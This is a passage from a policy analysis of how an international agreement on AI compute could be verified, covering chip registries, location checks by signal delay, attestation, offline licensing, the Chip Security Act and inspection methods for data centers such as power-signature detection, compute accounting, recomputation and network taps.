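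Dividing these values by about $31,000, the 2025 price of an H100, gives numbers of H100s, which are easier to compare with an agreement's threshold. The real numbers of chips are probably lower, because servers contain other expensive parts.

| Case | Reported value | H100s that the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on regional trade routes, found by C4ADS | $13.4 million | about 430 |
| Chips reaching China in three months, found by the Financial Times | $1 billion | about 32,000 |
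| Servers in the Super Micro case | $2.5 billion | about 80,000 |

The total of these cases isn't an estimate of all smuggling, because the cases may overlap and investigators don't find everything. But even the smallest involved more than 320 H100s, the number that could break the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues in 90 days. Breaking Aguirre's ban would take 320,000, or about four cases the size of Super Micro's. A registry that missed as many chips as American export controls do would be useless for enforcing the lower threshold but might be good enough for the higher one.

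Fewer chips should be smuggled if an international agreement backs the registry. The governments of the countries where smugglers operate now have limited reasons to help Washington, and the Chinese government has none. If these governments had signed an agreement, they would owe other members an explanation when a shipment went missing. This doesn't help if a government is itself smuggling chips, though it would still have to get them from companies and countries that report to the registry.

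The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report for IAPS. The administration has asked for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar doubts that this would be enough. Informants are a cheap source of help. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected after a successful tip about chip smuggling.

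Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay in other countries, and a record of a chip's location would not reveal who is renting it. In November 2026 the bureau issued rules against using such rentals to get around export restrictions. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

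### Checking location by signal delay

A registry would be more reliable if chips could confirm their own location between inspections. The usual proposal relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends a random number to a chip from a known location. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

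Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 1 millisecond, the chip is at most 150 km away. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two thirds of that speed, which would put the chip within 100 km. A cautious inspector should use the longer distance, because a violator could send the signal by radio or laser through the air. The general rule is:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

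The random number prevents the chip's owner from preparing an answer in advance. The owner could put an ordinary computer next to the landmark, but that computer wouldn't have the key, so it would have to forward the number to the real chip and wait. The owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

Suppose a chip is supposed to be in the south of Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 750 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. Cables rarely run straight, and routers and the chip take time to respond. Every millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the maximum distance, so the precision depends on how well the inspector can predict or reduce the delay. The method works less well in Hanoi, which is less than 150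 km from the Chinese border. Additional landmarks would narrow the area.

Enforcing export controls mostly requires knowing which country a chip is in, and measuring signal delay works well for that. An arms-control inspector would rather know whether the chip is in a particular building. Confirming that it is even within 1.5 km would require a signal to make the round trip in 10 microseconds, and the chip would probably need longer than that just to compute a signature. Scher and Thiergart see some advantage in this imprecision, since a government may be willing to reveal a chip's general location but not its exact one.

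They consider theft of the private key the main security problem. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a small computer near the landmark and take the chip anywhere. Current chips are not secure enough to stop a well-equipped government from extracting the key. A smuggler with 10,000 chips might have to repeat the extraction 10,000 times, which would be a serious obstacle unless the chips shared a flaw that made the keys easier to extract.

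Chips that are switched off can't respond, so, as Avellar points out, the method is of little use during shipping and storage, when most smuggling seems to happen. Inspectors would have to treat a missing response as a warning and look for the chip, even though many unresponsive chips would be broken or waiting for installation. Avellar suggests following up with video calls or visits, but visits are expensive, and a company could stage a video tour or generate one with AI.

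### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, and Nvidia now offers a related tool. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a free program that data-center owners install to monitor their chips' temperature, power use and faults. The program also estimates the chips' location from their readings and network delays. It can't change anything on the machine, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can see what it collects.

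Installing it was initially optional. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to install it to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to chips. On November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia was under heavy political pressure at the time. Huang had admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials reportedly believed to be a Chinese spy, and her former employer was under investigation for smuggling.

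The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the worldwide count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, though that count includes other companies' products. Nvidia plans to use the tool to confirm chips' identities and locations during American government inspections, and will also visit some customers after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not said what happens to a customer who refuses.

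Fleet Intelligence shows that chip makers can collect location data on a commercial scale. It is less useful as a model for a treaty, because chip owners install the software themselves and can presumably remove it. It would catch a careless reseller more easily than a government that had planned its violation well in advance.

### Attestation of workloads

Attestation might let an inspector learn what a chip is doing, which location checks can't. Nvidia already offers a limited form of attestation, and its procedure is a good introduction to the more ambitious versions.

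At startup, the chip verifies that its manufacturer signed its firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, in a process called secure boot. Fleet Intelligence then collects measurements of the chip's firmware and settings. Even a small change to the software produces a different measurement. The chip signs the measurements, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. Customers can have this check run daily or on demand. It is available for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

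A chip that passes a check for genuine firmware could still be training anything. To attest to its workload, the chip would also have to record fingerprints of the program, the training data and the weights at regular intervals. An inspector could compare this log with the developer's declaration, ideally without seeing the weights. For example, if a developer declared that a cluster was answering customers' questions, the fingerprints of the weights should stay the same, rather than keep changing as they would in a training run.

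Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think this approach could eventually leave less room for error than any other they examined. But it is far from ready. A developer could disguise a program as harmless, and researchers still need a dependable way to check such code. The security also has to hold against governments that own the chips and can take their time dismantling them. Some installed chips could be used for this after a software update, while less secure ones might need replacing.

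### Offline licensing

Attestation produces evidence but doesn't stop anyone. Offline licensing, for which James Petrie published a firmware-based design in 2024, would make a chip stop working unless its owner kept renewing a license. It is "offline" because the chip needs no connection to the outside world. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer installs firmware that contains the licensing authority's public key.
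2. The authority signs a license that names one chip and allows it a fixed amount of computing.
3. The owner loads the license, from a portable drive if necessary, and the chip checks the signature.
4. The chip subtracts its work from the allowance as it runs.
5. When the allowance is used up, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new license.

Licenses that run out would greatly reduce the problem of missing chips, since a smuggler could use the chips only until then. How much they would help depends on how much work each license allows. Suppose 10,000 H100s vanish with licenses for another 30 days' work. At 40% of full speed, they could still perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the threshold for the ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues. With one day's work left, they could perform only about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Shorter licenses are safer, but they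 require more paperwork and make it more likely that a compliant data center has to stop because someone sent the renewal late.

Because the design relies on firmware, manufacturers might be able to add it to chips they have already sold. Those chips would have to reject altered firmware, block downgrades to older versions, and store the remaining allowance where the owner couldn't reset it. An owner who expected to violate the agreement would have a reason not to install the update, so inspectors would need to watch the installation. A government with a good laboratory might still defeat the mechanism by attacking the hardware directly.

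Koopmanschap and Barten include this kind of licensing in three of their eight proposals, and value it because it would let inspectors spend less time on site. Licensing doesn't show what a chip computes, so the authority would still need another reason to believe the owner deserved a new license.

### Limits on links between chips

Large training runs need many chips to work together, and an agreement could make that difficult by restricting the connections between them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would carry enough text to serve customers but too little data for the chips to join a large training run.

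Training a model across several groups of chips requires far more traffic than sending out generated text. A group that produces 100,000 tokens per second, at 4 bytes each, outputs 0.4 megabytes per second. Groups that train a model together have to keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of corrections, at one byte each, is a terabyte. A link of 1 megabyte per second could carry all of the text but would need more than 11 days to send one set of corrections, and a training run normally requires many thousands of sets.

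Developers are looking for ways to train with slower connections, since this would save money even without an agreement. If they could shrink the corrections a hundredfold and exchange them a hundred times less often, the exchanges would take only about 100 seconds per training step over the same link, which a patient violator might accept. The groups could also produce text that someone uses to train a model elsewhere.

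A group of chips can also train a model on its own. At 40% of full speed, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so enforcing the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would require smaller groups or another check. Groups of 128 would be small enough for Aguirre's proposed ban.

Scher and Thiergart believe data centers could introduce these limits with minor changes to existing technology and without showing inspectors any code. The limits would work on chips already in use. Someone could bypass the limits by plugging in another cable, so they require cameras and visits.

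### Flexible guarantees

Petrie and colleagues have proposed a more general device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It would put a secure processor next to the AI chip to enforce whatever rules the parties have agreed on. The secure processor might save samples of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared workload, or control which other chips it can communicate with. The guarantee is flexible because much of it is software, so governments could lower a compute threshold without replacing the hardware. A protective enclosure around both processors would destroy the AI chip if someone tried to open the enclosure.

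MIRI notes that the second processor has much less work to do than an advanced AI chip, so it might be easier to make. More countries could then manufacture it, or at least understand it well enough to inspect it.

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected that one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. That looks optimistic, because in July 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that engineers still had to design suitable devices for intercepting data between chips, or find them among existing products. They agreed that some versions could be retrofitted but thought the strongest would require new hardware around the chip. A self-destructing enclosure also has to withstand heat, vibration and ordinary repairs without triggering, or it will ruin expensive chips whose owners did nothing wrong.

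| Mechanism | Maturity | Main way to defeat it | Use with installed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Demonstrated on H100s | Extract the private key | Yes, if the chip can sign messages |
| Attestation of firmware | In commercial use | Extract the key or exploit a flaw | Some recent chips |
| Attestation of workload | Research | Disguise the program or break the chip's security | Some; less secure chips may need replacing |
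| Offline licensing | Design | Attack the firmware or the stored allowance | Possibly, through a firmware update |
| Limits on links | Close to existing technology | Add a connection or train with less traffic | Yes, with inspectors on site |
| Flexible guarantees | Design | Open the enclosure without triggering it | Some versions |

Chip-tracking and verification devices that would work against a determined government mostly don't exist yet. For the next few years, an agreement would have to rely on people to count chips and monitor the entrances to the buildings that hold them.

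### The American chip-security bill

The Chip Security Act has come closer to becoming law than any other proposal to track chips or build checks into them. Its history shows how much such proposals have to be scaled back to win support.

Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who once designed computer chips, told Reuters that he wanted rules requiring chips to report their location and preventing those without a valid export license from starting. Only the location requirement survived in recognizable form. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* analyzed a draft that prohibited features capable of disabling a chip without due process and left performance limits to a later study.

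The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes it as a light-touch bill that doesn't force companies to install location-tracking technology or remote shut-off. The Commerce Department would have a year to require some way of detecting illegal diversion of chips, and could waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

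In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the committee's definition of a security mechanism, which includes software, hardware and periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department could therefore choose audits and require no changes to the chips. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, and a company that knows the date can return its chips before the auditors arrive. This is a good point, though the quoted wording would also allow the department to order surprise audits.

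The industry's position has been unclear. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, complains that trade associations want companies to test the technology on a global scale before anyone has to deploy it, which is close to impossible. After Nvidia began requiring its own tracking software abroad in November, it became difficult to argue that tracking is infeasible, though it remains uncertain whether tracking can withstand a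 hostile government.

The Senate added the Chip Security Act to its annual defense bill, along with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As of November, the Trump administration had discussed the bills with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include all three in the final defense package. Congress had not yet voted on the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

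If the bill becomes law, it will test registries and location checks in practice. Avellar argues more generally that governments can use export controls to try out methods that an AI agreement might need. But the bill covers only exported chips, and most of the chips that would interest a Chinese inspector are in the United States.

### The dispute over backdoors

Chinese officials see chip tracking as a threat. On July 31, 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful AI chip sold in China. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentions American lawmakers' demands for "tracking and positioning" functions and American experts' claims about "remote shutdown" technology. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors (hidden ways into a device) and submit evidence. Nvidia told the Associated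 Press that its chips have no backdoors that would allow remote access or control (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026, Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

Beijing has commercial and political reasons to discourage the use of American chips, so its complaint may not be entirely about security. But any government that depended on another country's chips would have good reason to worry about a proposal to make them stop working on command.

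Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* takes a similar view of shut-off mechanisms. It argues that a built-in switch gives hackers a single target whose failure could disable machines everywhere, including hospital scanners and air-traffic systems. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device introduced by the US National Security Agency in 1993 that let the government read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access made people distrust it. Nvidia says it prefers optional software that customers control.

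The argument is strong against a secret switch that one government or company controls, but weaker against location checks, which reveal where a chip is without letting anyone operate it. Optional software is a poor way to verify an agreement because the customer being inspected can choose not to use it.

Offline licensing is the hardest case, since an authority could stop another country's data centers by declining to renew their licenses. If the United States and China both had to sign each license, either could shut down the other's chips, but if one signature were enough, each would license its own. A panel that included other countries could decide disputes by majority vote, but both governments would have to accept that they might lose. Baker and colleagues also recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. This seems right, though it slows enforcement and gives violators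 time to use up their remaining allowance.

### Why each side has to inspect the hardware

Even a device that only reports information is useless unless both governments trust it. A signature shows that somebody had the right key, but not that the chip's report is accurate or that the manufacturer didn't keep a copy of the key.

In Nvidia's attestation system, Nvidia issues the certificates, publishes the values that a healthy chip should report, and runs the service that compares them with what a chip actually reports. An American official may find that adequate for checking a data center in Malaysia, but a Chinese official checking one in Texas would have to rely on an American company that must obey American law. An American official would have the same problem if Huawei made the chips and the Chinese government said they were idle. Data center owners also fear that an inspector's device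 will steal weights or give a foreign intelligence service a way into the network.

Publishing a design only partly eases both fears, because a factory could build something different. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet the devices. They call for open-source security designs and better ways to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published blueprint. The two governments could choose devices at random from each batch, take some apart and install the rest.

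Sampling works well if inspectors can recognize an altered device. If a violator has altered 320 devices out of 100,000, taking 935 apart gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the devices were H100s, this would destroy nearly $30 million worth of chips, which is a good argument for putting the checks in a cheap separate device. If the manufacturer had put the same backdoor in every device, inspectors would need to take only one apart. But a change to a few of the billions of transistors in a modern chip can be extremely hard to see, and Baker and colleagues still list comparing a scanned chip with its design as an unsolved problem.

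## Inspecting declared data centers

When a government declares a data center, inspectors know where its chips are but still have to find out how they are being used. Inspectors can learn a good deal from a site visit, seals and cameras. Telling approved work from a forbidden training run is harder, and requires either deep access to the operator's systems or devices that engineers have only begun to test.

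### What inspectors can do without new technology

Inspectors would begin by comparing the building with its plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this at nuclear plants, often while they are under construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers, where a hidden room could hold an undeclared cluster. The inspectors would then count the servers, open a random selection to see whether each holds the declared number of chips, and fit the racks with seals that break if somebody opens a rack. Data centers usually have security cameras already, but inspectors would want the kind the nuclear agency uses, which show whether anyone has tampered with them.

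Inspectors can tell from the chip count alone that some data centers couldn't break a limit by themselves. By the formula used earlier, a data center with 300 H100s can't quite reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and one with 100,000 would reach less than a third of 10²⁷. Scher and Thiergart would exclude facilities that are too small to break the rules, but 64 groups of 5,000 chips working together would have the 320,000 H100s needed to break Aguirre's ban in 90 days. Inspectors therefore have to add up a country's chips before deciding that any one building is harmless.

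The easiest claim to check is that chips are switched off. The operator cuts the power to a rack, inspectors seal the switch, and a meter shows whether electricity is still flowing. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 320 of them running in secret would draw more than 200 kilowatts in a hall that should draw almost nothing. In a working data center with 10,000 H100s, the same chips would account for about 3% of the power, which could easily pass for an ordinary fluctuation. But 10,000 H100s are worth about $310 million, so governments will want to use most of their chips for permitted work rather than switch them off.

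Inspectors can also trace the cables between servers. An operator who claims only to answer customers' questions may not need some of the fast links, so inspectors could have these unplugged and seal the empty sockets. Like the limits on links discussed earlier, this would slow a large training run but would not show that nobody is attempting one.

Scher and Thiergart stress that inspectors with enough access often don't need new technology. If they could read the code, the list of jobs and the system's records, they could settle many cases without new devices. Governments are unlikely to allow this access in every building, because it would expose commercial and military secrets. Most technical proposals are therefore designed to establish what the chips are doing without showing inspectors the weights or the data.

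### Telling training from other work

The main objection to inspecting known facilities is Koonin's remark that training looks like weather forecasting from the outside. Some supporters of inspections have said much the same. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed one of the earliest detailed schemes for monitoring training. He wrote that there was no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or modeling the climate, and he would have exempted some chips from monitoring until someone found a way to tell.

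Koonin is right about satellite images and electricity bills, but a meter that takes more frequent power readings can detect a regular pattern in training. The chips draw a lot of power while computing, then less while they exchange corrections to the weights, and they repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle because requests arrive at random and the mix of work keeps changing.

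Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter on a data center's power supply could detect this rhythm. The rhythm drifts when chips overheat or slow down, so they used a sonar method for tracking a shifting tone through noise. With at least two meter readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

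They also tried eight ways of disguising a run, and only an extreme version of one worked. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with one false alarm per thousand honest runs. In small-scale trials, a disguised run also needed 93% to 267% more compute to produce a model of the same quality. At that rate, a violator who would otherwise need 320 H100s would need between 620 and 1,170.

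These results come from a simulated data center in which one job uses 90% of the computing power. They don't show that a meter at the gate could find 320 chips among 100,000. The method also assumes that all the chips in a run update in step, and other jobs with a regular cycle can set it off. An alarm would therefore be a reason to ask questions, not proof of a violation.

Sensors closer to the chips give clearer readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson 2026) summarizes two earlier experiments in which software learned from labeled examples to recognize AI training. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current a chip drew and identified training with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own sensors and reached 98%. Both methods did much worse against some disguises the software had not seen before. Detection fell to 43% in one of Rahman and Tajdari's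 tests. It fell to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's, but returned to at least 98% when they added another test.

Kimpson instead recorded what approved work looks like and flagged everything else, so inspectors who use this method don't have to guess how someone might disguise a forbidden run. He clamped a probe around the supply cable of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary inference. The software caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work.

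At that rate, a large facility with 10,000 chips and a probe on each would have more than a thousand false alarms an hour, which is far too many. Inspectors could cope by responding only when many chips raise alarms together or keep raising them for days, since a serious violation would occupy hundreds of chips for weeks.

The recording of approved work is a more serious weakness. If inspectors leave out some kind of permitted work, the alarm goes off almost constantly whenever the chip does that work, so they will notice the gap. But if an operator manages to train a model during the recording, the software can learn to treat training as normal, and the alarm may not go off when it should. Inspectors would need firm control of the chips while they record. Kimpson also used only one chip and a tiny model with 168 million parameters, and he did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise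 to evade the detector.

So the objection holds for anyone who must monitor from outside, and probably for a small run in a large facility with one meter. It seems wrong for a run that uses most of a metered data center and for any run on chips with their own probes, though both conclusions rest on early evidence.

Most proposals permit some training. Even a classifier that identified training perfectly could not distinguish permitted runs from forbidden ones, because both have the same pattern of activity. Baker and colleagues treat classification as a supplement for this reason. To enforce a compute threshold, inspectors also have to know how much computing went into each run.

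### Accounting for all the computing

A data center has a fixed number of chip-hours, so an operator can demonstrate compliance by showing how they were used. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors check that it is accurate. Any chip-hours left unaccounted for must be too few for a violation.

Operators of larger data centers have to account for a larger share of their chips' time. A facility with 1,000 H100s has 90,000 chip-days available over 90 days. If the operator can account for 85,000, the other 5,000 would be enough for about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% of full speed, well below the level banned in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. At a facility with ten times as many chips, the same unexplained share would allow 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above that level.

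A power meter seems like a natural way to check the register, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing even a perfect meter would fail to rule out. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the numbers being multiplied, the format they are stored in and the chip's voltage. An inspector who sees a high reading can't tell whether the declared work was expensive or the chips were also doing something else. The amount of hidden work that the energy reading leaves possible is roughly:

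hidden share = declared share × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The full formula adds a term for uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and requires the hidden work to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. All shares are fractions of what the machine could do at full speed.

On Nvidia A100 chips, the hidden share was 116% in the worst case. It can exceed 100% because hidden work might use lower-precision numbers, which the chips process faster. A schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work could hide at least 41%. Since ordinary training runs at about 40% of full speed, a power meter alone can't rule out an entire extra training run.

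If inspectors can rerun the declared work under the same conditions as well as read the power meter, and the operator accepts other restrictions, the hidden share falls a lot, to 5.9% at best. Assuming the figure also holds for H100s, an operator with about 2,200 of them could still hide 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, but would need about 2.2 million to hide 10²⁷. Power readings could therefore support a high threshold quite well, but a low one would also require a more precise method.

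Some checks of the register need only common sense. In an example from Baker and colleagues, an AI company raises suspicion by claiming to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. Jobs that run much more slowly than they should are also suspicious, because the chips may have been running something else.

### Training logs and recomputation

Shavit's scheme would let inspectors check what a chip computed months later. It has five steps:

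1. At random moments, a chip's firmware copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes at all.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the weights from along the way.
3. Inspectors select chips at random, compare their serial numbers with the registry, look for signs of tampering and collect the fingerprints.
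4. The developer produces the transcript that explains each fingerprint.
5. Inspectors rerun parts of the transcript, starting from one saved copy of the weights, and see whether they arrive at the next.

The scheme relies on training being almost completely determined by its starting point, data and settings. A developer trying to pass off a forbidden run as a permitted one would have to invent a different training history that produces the same millions or billions of weights, which is probably very hard. Failing to produce a transcript for a fingerprint would itself be evidence of a violation. Inspectors could do the reruns in a secured cluster to check whether the run complied without removing the weights.

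Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors would recompute a sample. Suppose a data center with 3,200 H100s submits a log for 90 days, which inspectors divide into 2,160 hourly segments. If each segment has the same chance of selection, and recomputation always exposes a false one, then:

chance of catching a false log = 1 − (1 − share recomputed)^(number of false segments)

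At 40% of full speed, this data center performs about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP in an hour, 10²³ in a day and 10²⁴ in nine days.

| Share recomputed | One false hour | One false day | Nine false days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 21% | 89% |
| 2% | 2% | 38% | 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 71% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% | over 99.9% |

If a data center falsified enough log entries to hide 10²⁴ FLOP, recomputing 2% of the log would almost certainly expose the falsification, and 64 H100s could do this as fast as the data center produces the log. Smaller falsifications are much harder to find. If recomputation exposes a false segment only half the time, inspectors have to recompute twice as much for about the same chance of detection.

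They also have to reach enough chips to find a fingerprint from a forbidden run. Shavit wanted a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, and assumed that each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average. For runs that use a small part of the world's chips, his formula comes to roughly:

inspections per year = 2.4 × total number of chips ÷ number of chips in the forbidden run

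He estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million future chips would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The number of inspections needed depends heavily on the compute threshold. Enforcing a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.5 million inspections a year and 1,500 inspectors. Enforcing one of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 1,500 inspections a year, which two inspectors could handle. These estimates are for 20 million H100s, close to the present number of frontier AI chips, and a training run that lasts a year at full speed, as Shavit assumes. They also assume that the run reaches twice the threshold, because a fingerprint from before the threshold doesn't prove a violation.

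When inspectors recompute a result, their numbers may differ slightly from the original because chips round their results, and the rounding can vary with the hardware or the order of the calculation. If inspectors tolerate small differences, a false result might pass as a rounding error. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which is about customers checking a cloud company's work, uses matching hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the records and requires the recomputed numbers to agree within a set tolerance. Its method divides the work into blocks that different machines can check at the same time.

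Inspectors checking inference may not need to allow for small mismatches. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting a language model's exact output on four types of Nvidia chip, including the A100 and the H100. The inspector has to know the weights, the software versions, the hardware setup and how many requests the chips were processing together. The number of requests changes constantly, so an operator would have to log it. Shavit did not expect a large training run to repeat so exactly.

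A developer might also design code or data to pass a partial rerun without having done the declared work, as Baker and colleagues point out. They suggest additional tests but list this as an open research question. Shavit's scheme also needs logging firmware and secure chips, which are mostly missing, as described in the previous section.

### Network taps

Recomputation is more convincing if inspectors have a record that the operator can't rewrite. A network tap is a device on a cable that copies or fingerprints the data passing through it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a tap on every cable that connects a data center with the outside world. The tap computes hashes of the traffic and sends only these to the inspectors, while the operator stores the traffic. Inspectors can later pick any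 hash and ask the operator to reproduce the data and the computation behind it in a secured facility.

The device has no processor that both sides have to trust. A glass splitter divides the light in an optical cable, so the operator can see everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that it contains only the expected hashes. The device also evens out the timing of messages and replaces the parts of their headers that a sender can normally choose, because someone could use either to smuggle information out. Both sides contribute random numbers to generate the replacement values, and neither controls the result.

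Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the amount of traffic. Inspectors would therefore need no more checks at a huge data center than at a small one to detect the same share of false records, but that share would represent more computing at the huge data center.

These taps make it difficult to get a forbidden model out of the building or use it from elsewhere, but they don't stop anyone from training one inside. If a leak of 1 kilobyte per second went unnoticed, copying out a 1-terabyte model would take about 32 years. Somebody could carry it out on a drive much sooner, so the taps need guards and cameras around them.

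A tap on the links between chips would reveal more because it could record the corrections that chips exchange during training. Baker and colleagues think the strongest version would require changes to the hardware beside the chips, because the links run through proprietary equipment that is sometimes in the same package as the chips. Cankaya and colleagues' simpler device exists only as a design. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

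### Six layers

No single verification method is reliable enough yet, so Baker and colleagues propose combining several that would fail for different reasons. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and identified six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs and certificates signed by the chip | A state may break the chip's security |
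| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors and recomputation | Power and similar readings, plus reruns of declared work | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff who report violations on purpose | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Staff who reveal violations by accident | People can lie |
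| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Hard for other countries to check |

If each layer had a 70% chance of catching a violation and the layers failed independently, two together would have a 91% chance and three would have 97%. These figures are optimistic because a government hiding a training run may control the building, the chip supplier and the staff, and so might defeat several layers at once.

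The need for staff is still a real obstacle for a violator. OpenAI credited 287 of its people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini. A secret project could use a smaller, more carefully chosen group, and it will need even fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. Governments could introduce whistleblower programs and interviews now, whereas violators will probably be able to circumvent the layers that depend on chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

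### How close the technology is

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments could not verify rules on data-center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Governments would install simple verification devices in data centers and build a separate facility, checked by both sides, where inspectors could run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart sound more hopeful. They believe many agreements could likely be verified even if governments need verification very soon, although most of the methods they describe require years of research.

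The disagreement is mostly about access. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and use visits to make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies use AI, that an agreement covers even their most sensitive work, and that developers can spread a training run over small data centers at little cost. Under those assumptions, inspectors can't simply ask to see the code. Governments frightened enough to open their data centers could start verifying an agreement in much less than five years.

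*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post written for specialists, sets a more demanding test. It considers a case in which operators claim to be running only inference, and asks what would make it likely that the checks slow training substantially. Any one of three measures would do:

- accounting for more than 95% of the computation;
- erasing the chips' memory every few minutes;
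- recomputing outputs so accurately that hidden data could take up less than 0.01% of the traffic.

The post's author knew of no prototype that met any of them. But a later note in the post says that some prototypes would probably exist within months, and that accounting for memory and recomputing outputs would probably work.

The strictest power-based result comes close to the 95% mark, leaving 5.9% of a machine's capacity unexplained. But this figure is an estimate under the most favorable restrictions. Data centers also rarely run at full capacity, so 5.9% of capacity can be a larger share of the computing they actually do.

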